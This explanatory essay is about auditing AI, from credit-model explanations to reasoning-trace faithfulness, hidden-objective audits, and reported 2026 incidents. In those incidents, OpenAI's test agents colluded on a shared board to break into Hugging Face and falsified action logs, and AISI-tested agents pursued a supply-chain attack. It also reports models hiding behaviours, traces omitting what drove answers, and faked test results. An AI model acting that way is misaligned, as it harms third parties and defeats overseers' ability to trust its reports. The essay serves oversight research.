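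Bordt and colleagues advise an examiner with full access to test the system and ignore the company's explanations. The auditor may again do better to look for the penalty than to dispute the lender's description of it. If no one is willing to leave the lender any discretion, they see readable models as the only alternative to banning the system. They expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this against a company with something to hide.

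### Consistency checks across many decisions

People outside the company often cannot access its model, but they may be able to collect the letters it sends. Suppose a campaign group gathers thousands of the lender's decisions and explanations. If one letter says that people with clean records are refused when they earn less than £45,000, the group can look for approved applicants with clean records who earned £30,000. Many such applicants live outside district B, so the group would discover that the letter's explanation was incomplete.

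Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many decisions such a check requires. They treat a local explanation as a simple rule together with the range of cases to which it applies. An auditor tests it by checking how often the rule gives the wrong decision for other people within that range. SHAP doesn't fit this framework because its explanations don't specify a range.

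They prove that the amount of data needed grows roughly in inverse proportion to the share of the population that each explanation covers. If an explanation covers 1% of applicants, a group that wants about 30 comparable people has to collect about 3,000 decisions. If it covers one applicant in a million, the group needs about 30 million.

Explanations of complicated models can cover extremely few people. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe an artificial dataset in which the cases lie on three nested spheres, and those on the middle sphere get the opposite decision from the others. Someone explains a case on the outer sphere with a linear rule that applies to everything within a certain distance. The rule either gets at least a sixth of the cases in its range wrong or covers no more than

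3^(1 − d)

of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, as in the German loan data, that would be less than one case in a billion. Real loan data may be much kinder than this, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think that explanations based on anchors can be checked when the data form a table with few features. For high-dimensional data such as images, they expect the check to be practically impossible.

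Passing the check is also weak evidence. A rule that applied only to the applicant who received it would never be wrong about anyone else, but it would tell the applicant nothing beyond the decision. The lender's letter would also pass if its rule were limited to people in district B, since everyone there with a clean record does need £45,000. The campaign group would then have to compare letters from different districts to find the penalty. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can't guarantee that explanations are trustworthy without access to the model, and recommend an independent auditor with that access.

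### Proof that an explanation was computed correctly

A company could keep its model secret and still prove that it computed its explanations as promised. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) does this with cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, the tools that Kroll and colleagues proposed for proving that the same rule applied to everyone.

The lender first publishes a commitment to its model's parameters. It also publishes or commits to the settings of the explanation method, a version of LIME. The applicant receives an explanation with each decision, and a proof that the lender computed the explanation from the committed model with those settings.

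LIME uses random variants of the applicant, so a lender could also try many random draws and send the explanation it liked best. To prevent this, the lender commits to a random number in advance and the applicant supplies another. The two numbers together determine the variants, so neither side can control them.

Such proofs used to be very slow. The researchers saved time by proving that LIME's fitted formula is close enough to the best possible one, instead of repeating the whole search for it inside the proof. On three standard datasets, two of them about credit, producing the proof took at most about a minute and a half, and checking it took at most 0.12 seconds. A variant that first finds the nearest case with the opposite decision and then explains the model's behaviour there took nearly five minutes.

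The neural networks in these tests had two layers of 16 units each and fewer than 1,000 parameters, whereas the lender's learned model has five million. The researchers had to round the parameters to fit the cryptographic software, which reduced accuracy by about one percentage point. A lender with a large model and thousands of applicants a day would need a much faster system, or would have to produce proofs only on request.

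ExpProof has limits that are harder to fix than its speed. It can't stop a company from building a model designed to mislead, and the paper says that preventing this would require a proof of how the company trained the model. The paper also says that a trustworthy explanation has to be faithful and stable as well as verifiable, and the method only makes it verifiable.

The applicant can therefore be certain that the lender ran LIME correctly and still receive a misleading explanation. If the lender committed to a narrow neighbourhood, everyone in district B earning £40,000 would get an accurate explanation with a valid proof, but the explanation would leave out the penalty on higher earners.

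## Language models and AI agents

So far, every explanation of the lender's learned model has come from an analyst or a separate program. A language model, which writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, can produce its own explanation. Suppose the lender uses a language model to read each application in full and decide whether to approve it. A refused applicant can ask the model why and get a clear, courteous paragraph within seconds.

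An applicant refused by a language model will understand its written explanation, but the explanation may not be true. Refusal letters often cite low income, so a model trained on them could give that reason to someone it refused because of their address. The applicant couldn't tell from the wording that the reason was false, whereas people shown a model's five million parameters could at least tell that they didn't understand them.

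Many models also write a reasoning trace before they answer, which researchers usually call a chain of thought. Fortune (2026) compares it to "thinking aloud". A trace is more likely to be accurate than an explanation written after the decision, because the trace is part of the model's input when it writes the decision. If the trace adds up an applicant's debts, the model may well use the total. But the trace doesn't record the billions of calculations the model performs for every word. An applicant's address could count against them in those calculations without appearing in the trace.

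Traces matter even more for AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a web browser or a command line so they can carry out a task over many steps. An auditor can usually see what an agent did from a log of its actions, but the trace is often the only direct record of what it was trying to do.

### Whether a trace mentions what mattered

The most common test of a trace's accuracy is a paired test with an extra step. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sets out the procedure:

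1. A model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researchers pick one of the other options at random and add a hint in front of the question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" that option.
3. The model answers again.
4. If it has switched to the hinted option, the researchers check whether its trace mentions the hint.

The score is the share of switched answers for which the trace mentions the hint. It excludes questions on which the model didn't switch, because nothing indicates that the hint affected those answers. An auditor of the lender could test an address the same way, by finding pairs of applications in which changing the address changes the decision and checking whether the traces mention it.

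Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested two models with six kinds of hint. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning trace mentioned the hint 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek R1. In one kind of hint, the researchers told the model that it had obtained the answer through unauthorised access. Claude's traces mentioned using this hint 41% of the time and R1's 19%. The researchers also trained models on questions where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint more than 99% of the time, but in most of these experiments fewer than 2% of traces mentioned it.

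An auditor who relied on Claude's traces would therefore have missed the hint in three-quarters of the cases where it mattered. Both models date from early 2025, and the rate varies considerably with the model and the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews this research and describes a study in which three reasoning models, including R1, produced substantially more faithful traces than comparable models without reasoning training. That study used only one kind of hint and one exam. Another study in the review found that a model's internal trace may be more faithful than the answer it shows the user, which is a reason to give auditors the trace as well as the reply to the applicant.

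In an older method, researchers change the trace instead of the question. They cut it short, insert a mistake or paraphrase it, and see whether the answer changes. If the lender's model reaches the same decision after they corrupt its sum of the applicant's debts, the decision probably didn't depend on that sum. This method tests whether the written reasoning affects the answer, whereas a hint test checks whether the reasoning omits something else that affected it.

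*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove that a reasoning trace is unfaithful. The hint might lead a model to consider an option that it then supports with a real argument. Searching for the hint's wording can also mislead, since a trace may mention a hint that had no influence. The paper's experiments used small models, so the results may not carry over to the largest ones.

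The dispute matters less to an auditor than it seems. A trace that gives the model's real reasoning but omits a person's address is useless for finding discrimination by address. *Lie to Me* calls this separate quality "monitorability" and reports that models can appear faithful yet be hard to monitor because their traces omit key factors. Model families differ widely in this respect.

Some evidence suggests that newer models' traces omit more. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who they thought they were talking to. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that the effects were small on average, but that models answered people from AI companies more cautiously. Older models' traces sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said this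 is "no longer visible" in newer models. The article gives no rates, so it is hard to know how general the change is.

These findings suggest that a trace, much like an explanation from the lender, can provide leads to test but should not end the investigation.

### Searching for a hidden objective

An auditor may also have to find a problem without knowing what to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether this is possible. They trained a language model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score its answers during training. The language model learned about these flaws from invented documents. One supposed flaw was a preference for recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong.

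Four teams then looked for what was wrong with the model without knowing its objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth, which could only submit prompts and read the replies, did not.

The successful teams questioned the model, searched the training data and examined the model's internals. For the last of these, they could use a sparse autoencoder, a separate program that breaks a model's internal activity down into thousands of features, each usually active for a recognisable topic. If a feature that responds to descriptions of reward models' flaws becomes active while the model writes a recipe, that is a strong clue.

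But the experiment can't show how much access to the model's internals helped, because the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights. That data contained the invented documents, and a team that found them had nearly found the answer. Four teams are also too few to establish a success rate.

### A benchmark of 56 models

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the human teams with an AI agent, which can repeat an audit many times. They made copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, and gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. They instilled each behaviour in some copies with sample conversations and in others with documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to admit to the behaviour, for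 a total of 56 models.

The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model and then submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools. Some of its success rates were:

| Tools in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue a piece of raw text, with many varied prompts | 58.0% |
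| Having the model write the user's next message, with many varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with many varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Altering the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box methods that used a helper model to write the varied prompts. Without the helper, they did no better than ordinary chat. These methods still require more control over the model than a public chat window gives, so an outsider with only that would be closer to the 35.5%.

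Tools that examine or alter a model's internals helped with only some models. On the models that were easiest to audit, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the models trained more effectively not to confess, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone. In one case, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat and 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, but two of the black-box tools raised this to 15 of 16.

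An agent could also fail to use the right evidence after a tool had found it. One model had learned to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder identified features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, a strong clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. People in the dog photograph experiment similarly overlooked faults that an explanation had highlighted.

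These results don't show that auditors can do without white-box access. The benchmark's tools didn't include training data, and Diakopoulos gives a case where having the weights clearly helps, because an auditor can train a model further to see whether its safety guardrails survive. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, since a regulator would want to know which of the ten was true. Sheshadri and colleagues add that behaviours planted by brief extra training may be easier to find than ones that emerge on their own. Even so, the average success rate on the hardest group of models was only 22.2%.

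### Reconstructing what OpenAI's agents did

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to investigate: two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had been using a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

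The investigators had three kinds of evidence about the agents:

| Evidence | What it consisted of | What it could show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | About 63,000 messages and 6,000 files from the main board | How agents shared information and divided up work | Agents also communicated in other places |
| Action logs | Commands and their results, in about 1,300 transcripts | What each agent did | Small gaps, no exact times for individual actions, and some false entries |
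| Reasoning text | Unedited traces in the same transcripts | What agents wrote about their aims | A trace can leave out what mattered |

The investigators checked the sources against each other by taking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had sent each one. They estimated from this that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained actions that an agent had deliberately recorded incorrectly. The investigators found only small tests that were easy to spot, but could not rule out subtler false entries.

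The reasoning text mattered most for the question of motive. An agent that breaks into a company's datasets could be trying to steal the answers to its tasks or to learn how a program would score its work, and the log might look the same in both cases. Wijk and colleagues concluded that learning about the scoring was the main motive, based partly on what the agents wrote in their traces and partly on what they told each other. The agents' actions also fit this conclusion, because some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others information about the scorer.

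The traces are fairly convincing here because they incriminate the agents that wrote them. Agents wrote that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and joined it anyway. A trace written to make an agent look good would not have included that. Traces have been found to omit things, however, which makes them less reliable for the agents that wrote nothing suspicious.

The choice of transcripts affected what the investigators could learn. OpenAI first gave them about 285, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion, so the set was bound to include few agents that used the board but stayed out of the attack. On their third visit, the investigators received 1,196 transcripts, selected by whether the agent had interacted with the board. They could then estimate that more than 90% of the 533 agents active during the main phase had joined the attack.

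Nobody could read all this material, because many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long and the investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises. They used about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading, and it produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. About 5% of the agents involved in the attack had been running on the same model. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch the model lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

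The other 95% ran on an unreleased model that the investigators couldn't query, so they could study what its agents had done but couldn't change a fact and run the scenario again. The July investigation established a good deal about what the agents wrote and did, but OpenAI limited it to seven questions and excluded the origins of the behaviour in training. METR had earlier called for AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers look for the causes of the worst ones, according to The Decoder.

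### Replaying a scenario with one fact changed

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July 2026, during a routine test of AI agents' hacking ability. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off some safety filters. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 cases of unsanctioned action by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project. AISI said it knew of no resulting harm.

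AISI's own mistakes contributed to the models' conduct. According to Cyber Daily, it had set up tasks incorrectly, leaving them with no apparent solution, and hadn't told the models to avoid deceiving people because it didn't think it needed to. This makes it harder to say how much of the conduct was due to the model and how much to the test.

In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), AISI examined why Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, an attack on software that other programs depend on. An auditor can investigate a question like this by replaying the scenario with one fact changed. For example, the auditor could tell the agent in half the runs that its target is a real person with no connection to the test. This would be a paired test that varies the target's identity instead of the applicant's address. If the agent attacks only when it thinks the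 target is fictional, attacks should be rarer in those runs.

Asking a model whether it would attack a real person is much quicker than observing its behavior, but the answer could be a poor predictor of what it does. OpenAI's agents wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was unethical and took part in it anyway. An auditor who can observe what a system does shouldn't rely only on the system's account of itself, however articulate.

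A replay can also mislead the auditor. The agent might treat the statement about the real person as part of the exercise, so changing the text would not change how the agent treats the scenario. And if a newer model attacked less often in the same scenario, the auditor would have to work out whether it had been trained better or had recognised the test.

Replays also take many runs, because an agent can act differently each time, unlike the lender's formula. Suppose an agent attacks in 50% of runs, and an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40%. At the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, each version of the scenario needs about

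(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 385 runs

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for that threshold and that chance of detection. A pair of loan applications takes seconds to submit, but an agent's task may take hours or days.

### Evidence that only the auditor sees

METR's investigators could at least publish most of what they found about OpenAI's agents. Another METR team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and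 October 2025.

The public can examine only part of the evidence behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

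Anthropic's research was therefore auditable by METR and largely opaque to everyone else. This matters more because METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published figures are also open to dispute. Scores on Anthropic's own combined index of tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, but METR's estimate was only 1.4 when it included models from every developer. Someone who doubts the conclusion can't examine the interviews and internal data to see whether they would interpret them differently. Cryptographic proofs like those proposed for the lender don't solve this, since they can't show that a judgement was sensible, only that a calculation was correct.

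Even with redactions, the public learned something it couldn't have learned from Anthropic's own report. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version that METR read, in which the central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

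Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some information would help malicious actors or competitors if it became public, so the company instead gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. This is a reasonable way to handle the details of a training method, for example, but it works less well when the secret details are the main reason to believe the conclusion.

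Six weeks before METR's assessment came out, Cotra (2026) argued for a stricter standard in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity. She wants outside scientists to be able to form their own view from an evaluator's report, trusting the evaluator not to lie but without having to trust its judgement on difficult questions. Otherwise, she argues, it is very hard to tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. She accepts that companies will need some redactions. The assessment of Anthropic still falls well short of her standard, mostly because of what Anthropic withheld.

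### How auditors of frontier developers work

Much of the auditing of leading AI developers in early 2026 consisted of reading what the companies had written about themselves. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, it received five passages omitted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automating AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. One of METR's criticisms was that a staff survey provided weak evidence, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, only some of which METR had seen.

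This kind of review can expose a poor argument, as it did in May, but it is a weak check on facts the company left out. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it didn't ask for any redactions.

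In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to that of its employees. Six METR staff had company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with nothing, and that auditors mainly "need access to people". METR had this kind of access when it conducted fifteen interviews at Anthropic and spoke with nine researchers at OpenAI.

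Chiodo also warns that auditors who work at the company's offices and socialise with its staff may find it hard to criticise people who have become friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". Auditors who stay outside avoid this but may never hear about problems that staff discuss informally, so companies and auditors have to choose which risk to accept. Rotating the auditors, as some recommend for ordinary audit firms, would reduce the risk from friendships but lose some of the auditors' knowledge of the company.

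METR's independence is limited less by money than by its need for companies' permission. It takes no payment for these assessments, though it accepts free use of the companies' models. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But an evaluator that can see nothing without the company's consent is hardly independent operationally. Wijk and colleagues are unusually open about knowing that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They write that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI also limited them to thirty unedited excerpts from the agents' traces, although their private report to the company had more than a hundred.

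Krywko reports that the field also lacks an agreed standard for a rigorous audit. Cotra thinks that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify or disprove, and that outsiders should concentrate on producing evidence for now. An auditor can check the gap between two districts' approval rates against a limit of 10 percentage points, but no such limit exists for how willing an agent may be to attack a stranger's computer. By the strict definition of an audit, much of this work is closer to a scientific investigation.

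Auditors are also in short supply. Chiodo says an audit team needs someone with matching expertise for each role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can check that role's work. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and METR has also piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

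## What the law requires: explanations for people, records for inspectors

AI developers still largely decide whether outsiders may examine their most advanced models. Lenders have less choice about their credit models, because many countries require them to give refused applicants some kind of explanation and to let regulators see their records. The law generally treats these as separate duties, so a lender can fulfil one while breaking the other.

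In 2019, an EU expert group suggested that records could replace explanations in some cases. Its guidelines call for other measures, such as traceability and auditability, when technical constraints make an output impossible to explain, according to *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025). The lender could then tell an applicant that nobody can explain its learned model but that an inspector may examine it. The guidelines were not law, and in 2025 the EU's highest court took a stricter view of automated decisions about individuals.

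### A refused phone contract

A woman in Austria, called CK in the court papers, wanted a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The operator turned her down because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit assessments, had automatically rated her as a poor risk. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to give CK this information, and the company went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret.

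The company lost the case in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which did not explain her score. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, nevertheless decided that the company had done enough. The information also appeared to be wrong, because it showed CK as having very good credit, although she had lost the contract because of the real assessment.

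CK sued again, and a Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert said this included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people would get the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check the company's account. A campaign group could check the lender's letters in much the same way.

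The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which compared translations of the word "meaningful" in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The Dutch and Portuguese texts use words for "useful", the Romanian uses "relevant", and the English word can mean either intelligible or valuable. The Court treated these meanings as complementary. It then considered the information's purpose, which is to help people use their GDPR right to contest an automated decision. They can't do that effectively unless they understand the reasons for the decision, so the Court concluded that they have "a genuine right to an explanation".

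A company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the person should understand how the company used that data. Sending a complex formula or describing every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court also held that complexity does not excuse a company from explaining. The lender therefore couldn't just send an applicant the five million parameters of its learned model, or refuse to explain the model because it has so many. Its old formula has only three terms, so a letter that worked through it with the applicant's own figures might well be acceptable.

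The words "actually applied" mean that people are entitled to an accurate explanation. If Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the result it gave CK, it has to explain how it reached the real one. But CK can't verify that explanation on her own, and the Court did not simply award her the list of scores. A company that thinks the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision under which requests normally failed if they involved trade secrets.

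CK is therefore entitled to an explanation she can understand, and the authority or court can obtain the evidence to check it. This is a sensible way to protect real secrets, especially since the GDPR binds the authority's staff to confidentiality. But it depends on somebody pursuing the dispute, and the Luxembourg ruling came more than five years after the first Austrian judgment against the company.

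### Testing "earn £5,000 more"

The lender told the refused applicant by letter that an extra £5,000 of income would have been enough. The Court of Justice said that the Vienna court could accept this kind of explanation, called a counterfactual, which would tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The lender's letter has the right form, but it mentions only income, so the applicant can't tell that the lender also used their address and payment record. To be safe, the lender should list all three and say that the same applicant would have passed with an address outside district B. It could probably still withhold the number of points.

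Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, also gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the main elements of a decision that significantly affects them and of the role a high-risk AI system played in it. The Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use. The GDPR right that CK relied on covers decisions based solely on automated processing, whereas Article 86 also covers decisions that a loan officer makes on the basis of a score. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

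The old formula probably falls outside the AI Act, because a person wrote all its rules. If a learned model had produced the same refusal for the same reasons, the letter would fail under Article 86, because it doesn't state whether the score was final or a loan officer could have overruled it, and it omits the address, which is surely a main element of the decision.

In the United States, by contrast, the federal credit regulation *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a lender to give "specific" reasons for refusing credit and indicate the principal ones, either with the refusal or when the applicant asks. Saying that the applicant failed to reach the required score is not enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, and that the lender may not leave out a principal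 reason. The lender must disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who only just passed. Suppose that half of those who only just passed live in district B on £45,000 and half live elsewhere on £25,000, all with clean records. The points under the old formula are then:

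| | Income | Missed payments | District |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 16 | 0 | −8 |
| Average of all applicants | 20 | −2 | −2 |
| Applicant compared with all applicants | −4 | +2 | −6 |
| Average of those who only just passed | 14 | 0 | −4 |
| Applicant compared with those who only just passed | +2 | 0 | −4 |

The district is the main reason under both methods. Under the second, income isn't a reason, since the applicant earns more than the average person who only just passed. "Earn £5,000 more" is true, but giving it as the statement of reasons would break the American rule.

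Comparing the applicant only with their neighbours would hide the effect of the district, but the lender would struggle to defend that method. The commentary accepts alternatives only if their results are substantially similar to those of the two methods it describes.

A notice could comply with the rule and still be unhelpful. The CFPB lets lenders write "length of residence" without saying whether it was too short, so this lender could write just "district of residence; income". The applicant would learn which factors counted but not what would have changed the decision. In effect, the American rule requires a crude feature attribution, while a counterfactual may satisfy a European court, and the applicant could use both.

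The CFPB has also issued guidance on AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders had to give specific reasons for their decisions even if their algorithms were too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) told lenders not to pick reasons from the bureau's sample checklist if those reasons did not accurately reflect the decision. The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. It said in the Federal Register (2025) that it now wanted to issue guidance only when doing so was necessary and would reduce the burden of compliance.

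In *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, a column for mortgage lenders, Liput (2026) reports that the bureau issued circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026. Under the circular, as Liput describes it, lenders that use machine-learning models remain fully responsible for giving specific, accurate reasons. Liput may have confused it with the withdrawn circular 2022-03, which has a similar number and similar content.

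The regulation and its commentary still apply, so a lender must give accurate reasons even if its model is unreadable. But when the bureau withdrew its earlier guidance, it also announced it was cutting enforcement back to what statutes require. An applicant who receives a misleading notice may now have to rely on other federal agencies or the states, which have overlapping powers.

*What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado must disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan, and let them correct mistakes. The lender's letter contains none of that data. For the learned model, the full list would have 2,000 entries. An applicant could use it to find a missed payment that belonged to somebody else, but it wouldn't show which entries had affected the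 score.

### What inspectors can demand

The AI Act's record-keeping duties fall mainly on the provider, which develops a system or puts its name on it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. A lender that builds its own model is both. The table sets these duties beside the applicant's right to an explanation:

| Article | What it requires | Who benefits | Application date |
|---|---|---|---|
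| 11 | Technical documentation, kept up to date | Authorities | 2 December 2027 |
| 12 | Automatic logging throughout the system's life | Whoever monitors or investigates the system | 2 December 2027 |
| 13 | Instructions for interpreting the system's output | Deployers | 2 December 2027 |
| 74 | Access to documentation and data, and sometimes source code | Authorities | 2 August 2026, apparently |
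| 86 | An explanation of the decision | The affected person | 2 August 2026, apparently |

Article 11 requires documentation of the main design choices and the reasons for them. If a manager had decided to count addresses against people, an inspector could expect to find the reason there. But if the model had learned that penalty from old loans, the documentation might show only why the lender included addresses in the data.

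Under Article 74, an authority can get full access to the documentation and the provider's training and testing data. For a bank, the authority is normally the national financial supervisor. It can see source code only if it needs to in order to assess compliance and other checks have failed or proved insufficient. This order makes sense for a learned model, because its code reveals little about how the model treats an address. The model's parameters would be more useful, but Article 74 does not mention them. The refused applicant can complain to the authority but has no right under these articles to read the file.

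The later dates come from an amendment the EU adopted in 2026. According to the National Law Review, it took effect on 27 July and moved the obligations for high-risk uses such as credit assessment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The law firm Cuatrecasas specifies in its summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which contain Articles 11 to 13.

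Articles 74 and 86 are in a later chapter, and the Act's general application date is still 2 August 2026, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. On that reading, applicants already have a right to an explanation under Article 86. But the EU has postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a lender could argue that its model doesn't yet count as high-risk. Until a court decides, an applicant would be wiser to rely on the GDPR.

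Canadian banks and insurers have less than a year to show regulators how their AI makes decisions, according to *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* (Friesen, 2026). The federal financial supervisor's Guideline E-23, which takes effect on 1 May 2027, covers model risk, the harm an institution can suffer from a faulty or misused model. Under the guideline, institutions should keep an inventory of their models (including those they buy), rate each one by risk, and have it reviewed by people who did not develop it.

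These records are for a supervisor whose main concern is whether the institution is sound. An accurate model that penalised district B might raise no concern about soundness, because the lender would not be losing money. An inspector enforcing a discrimination statute might read the same file and object to the model.

In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, is also giving bank examiners a framework for reviewing AI, according to PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026). The article reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies in lending decisions.

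A CFPB rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed one of the standards an examiner could apply, the "effects test" in the agency's credit regulation, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a lending rule that disadvantaged a protected group even if it had not meant to discriminate. An outcome test that found a wide gap between ethnic groups would no longer establish a breach of the regulation by itself. Minutes and emails about the district penalty would matter more than approval rates, since an examiner would need evidence that the lender had treated people differently because of their ethnicity, for example by deliberately using district as a stand-in for it.

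### Mandatory and voluntary audits of frontier models

*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, published by the Transparency Coalition, a campaign group that contributed to some of the bills, describes laws that three American states passed in 2026 to develop outside auditing of AI. Only the Illinois law, SB 315, requires developers of frontier models to have an independent audit every year. It also regulates the auditors' access, how long developers keep the results, and what they publish. Developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which gives auditors written commitments to compare with the company's conduct, though the company largely writes those commitments itself.

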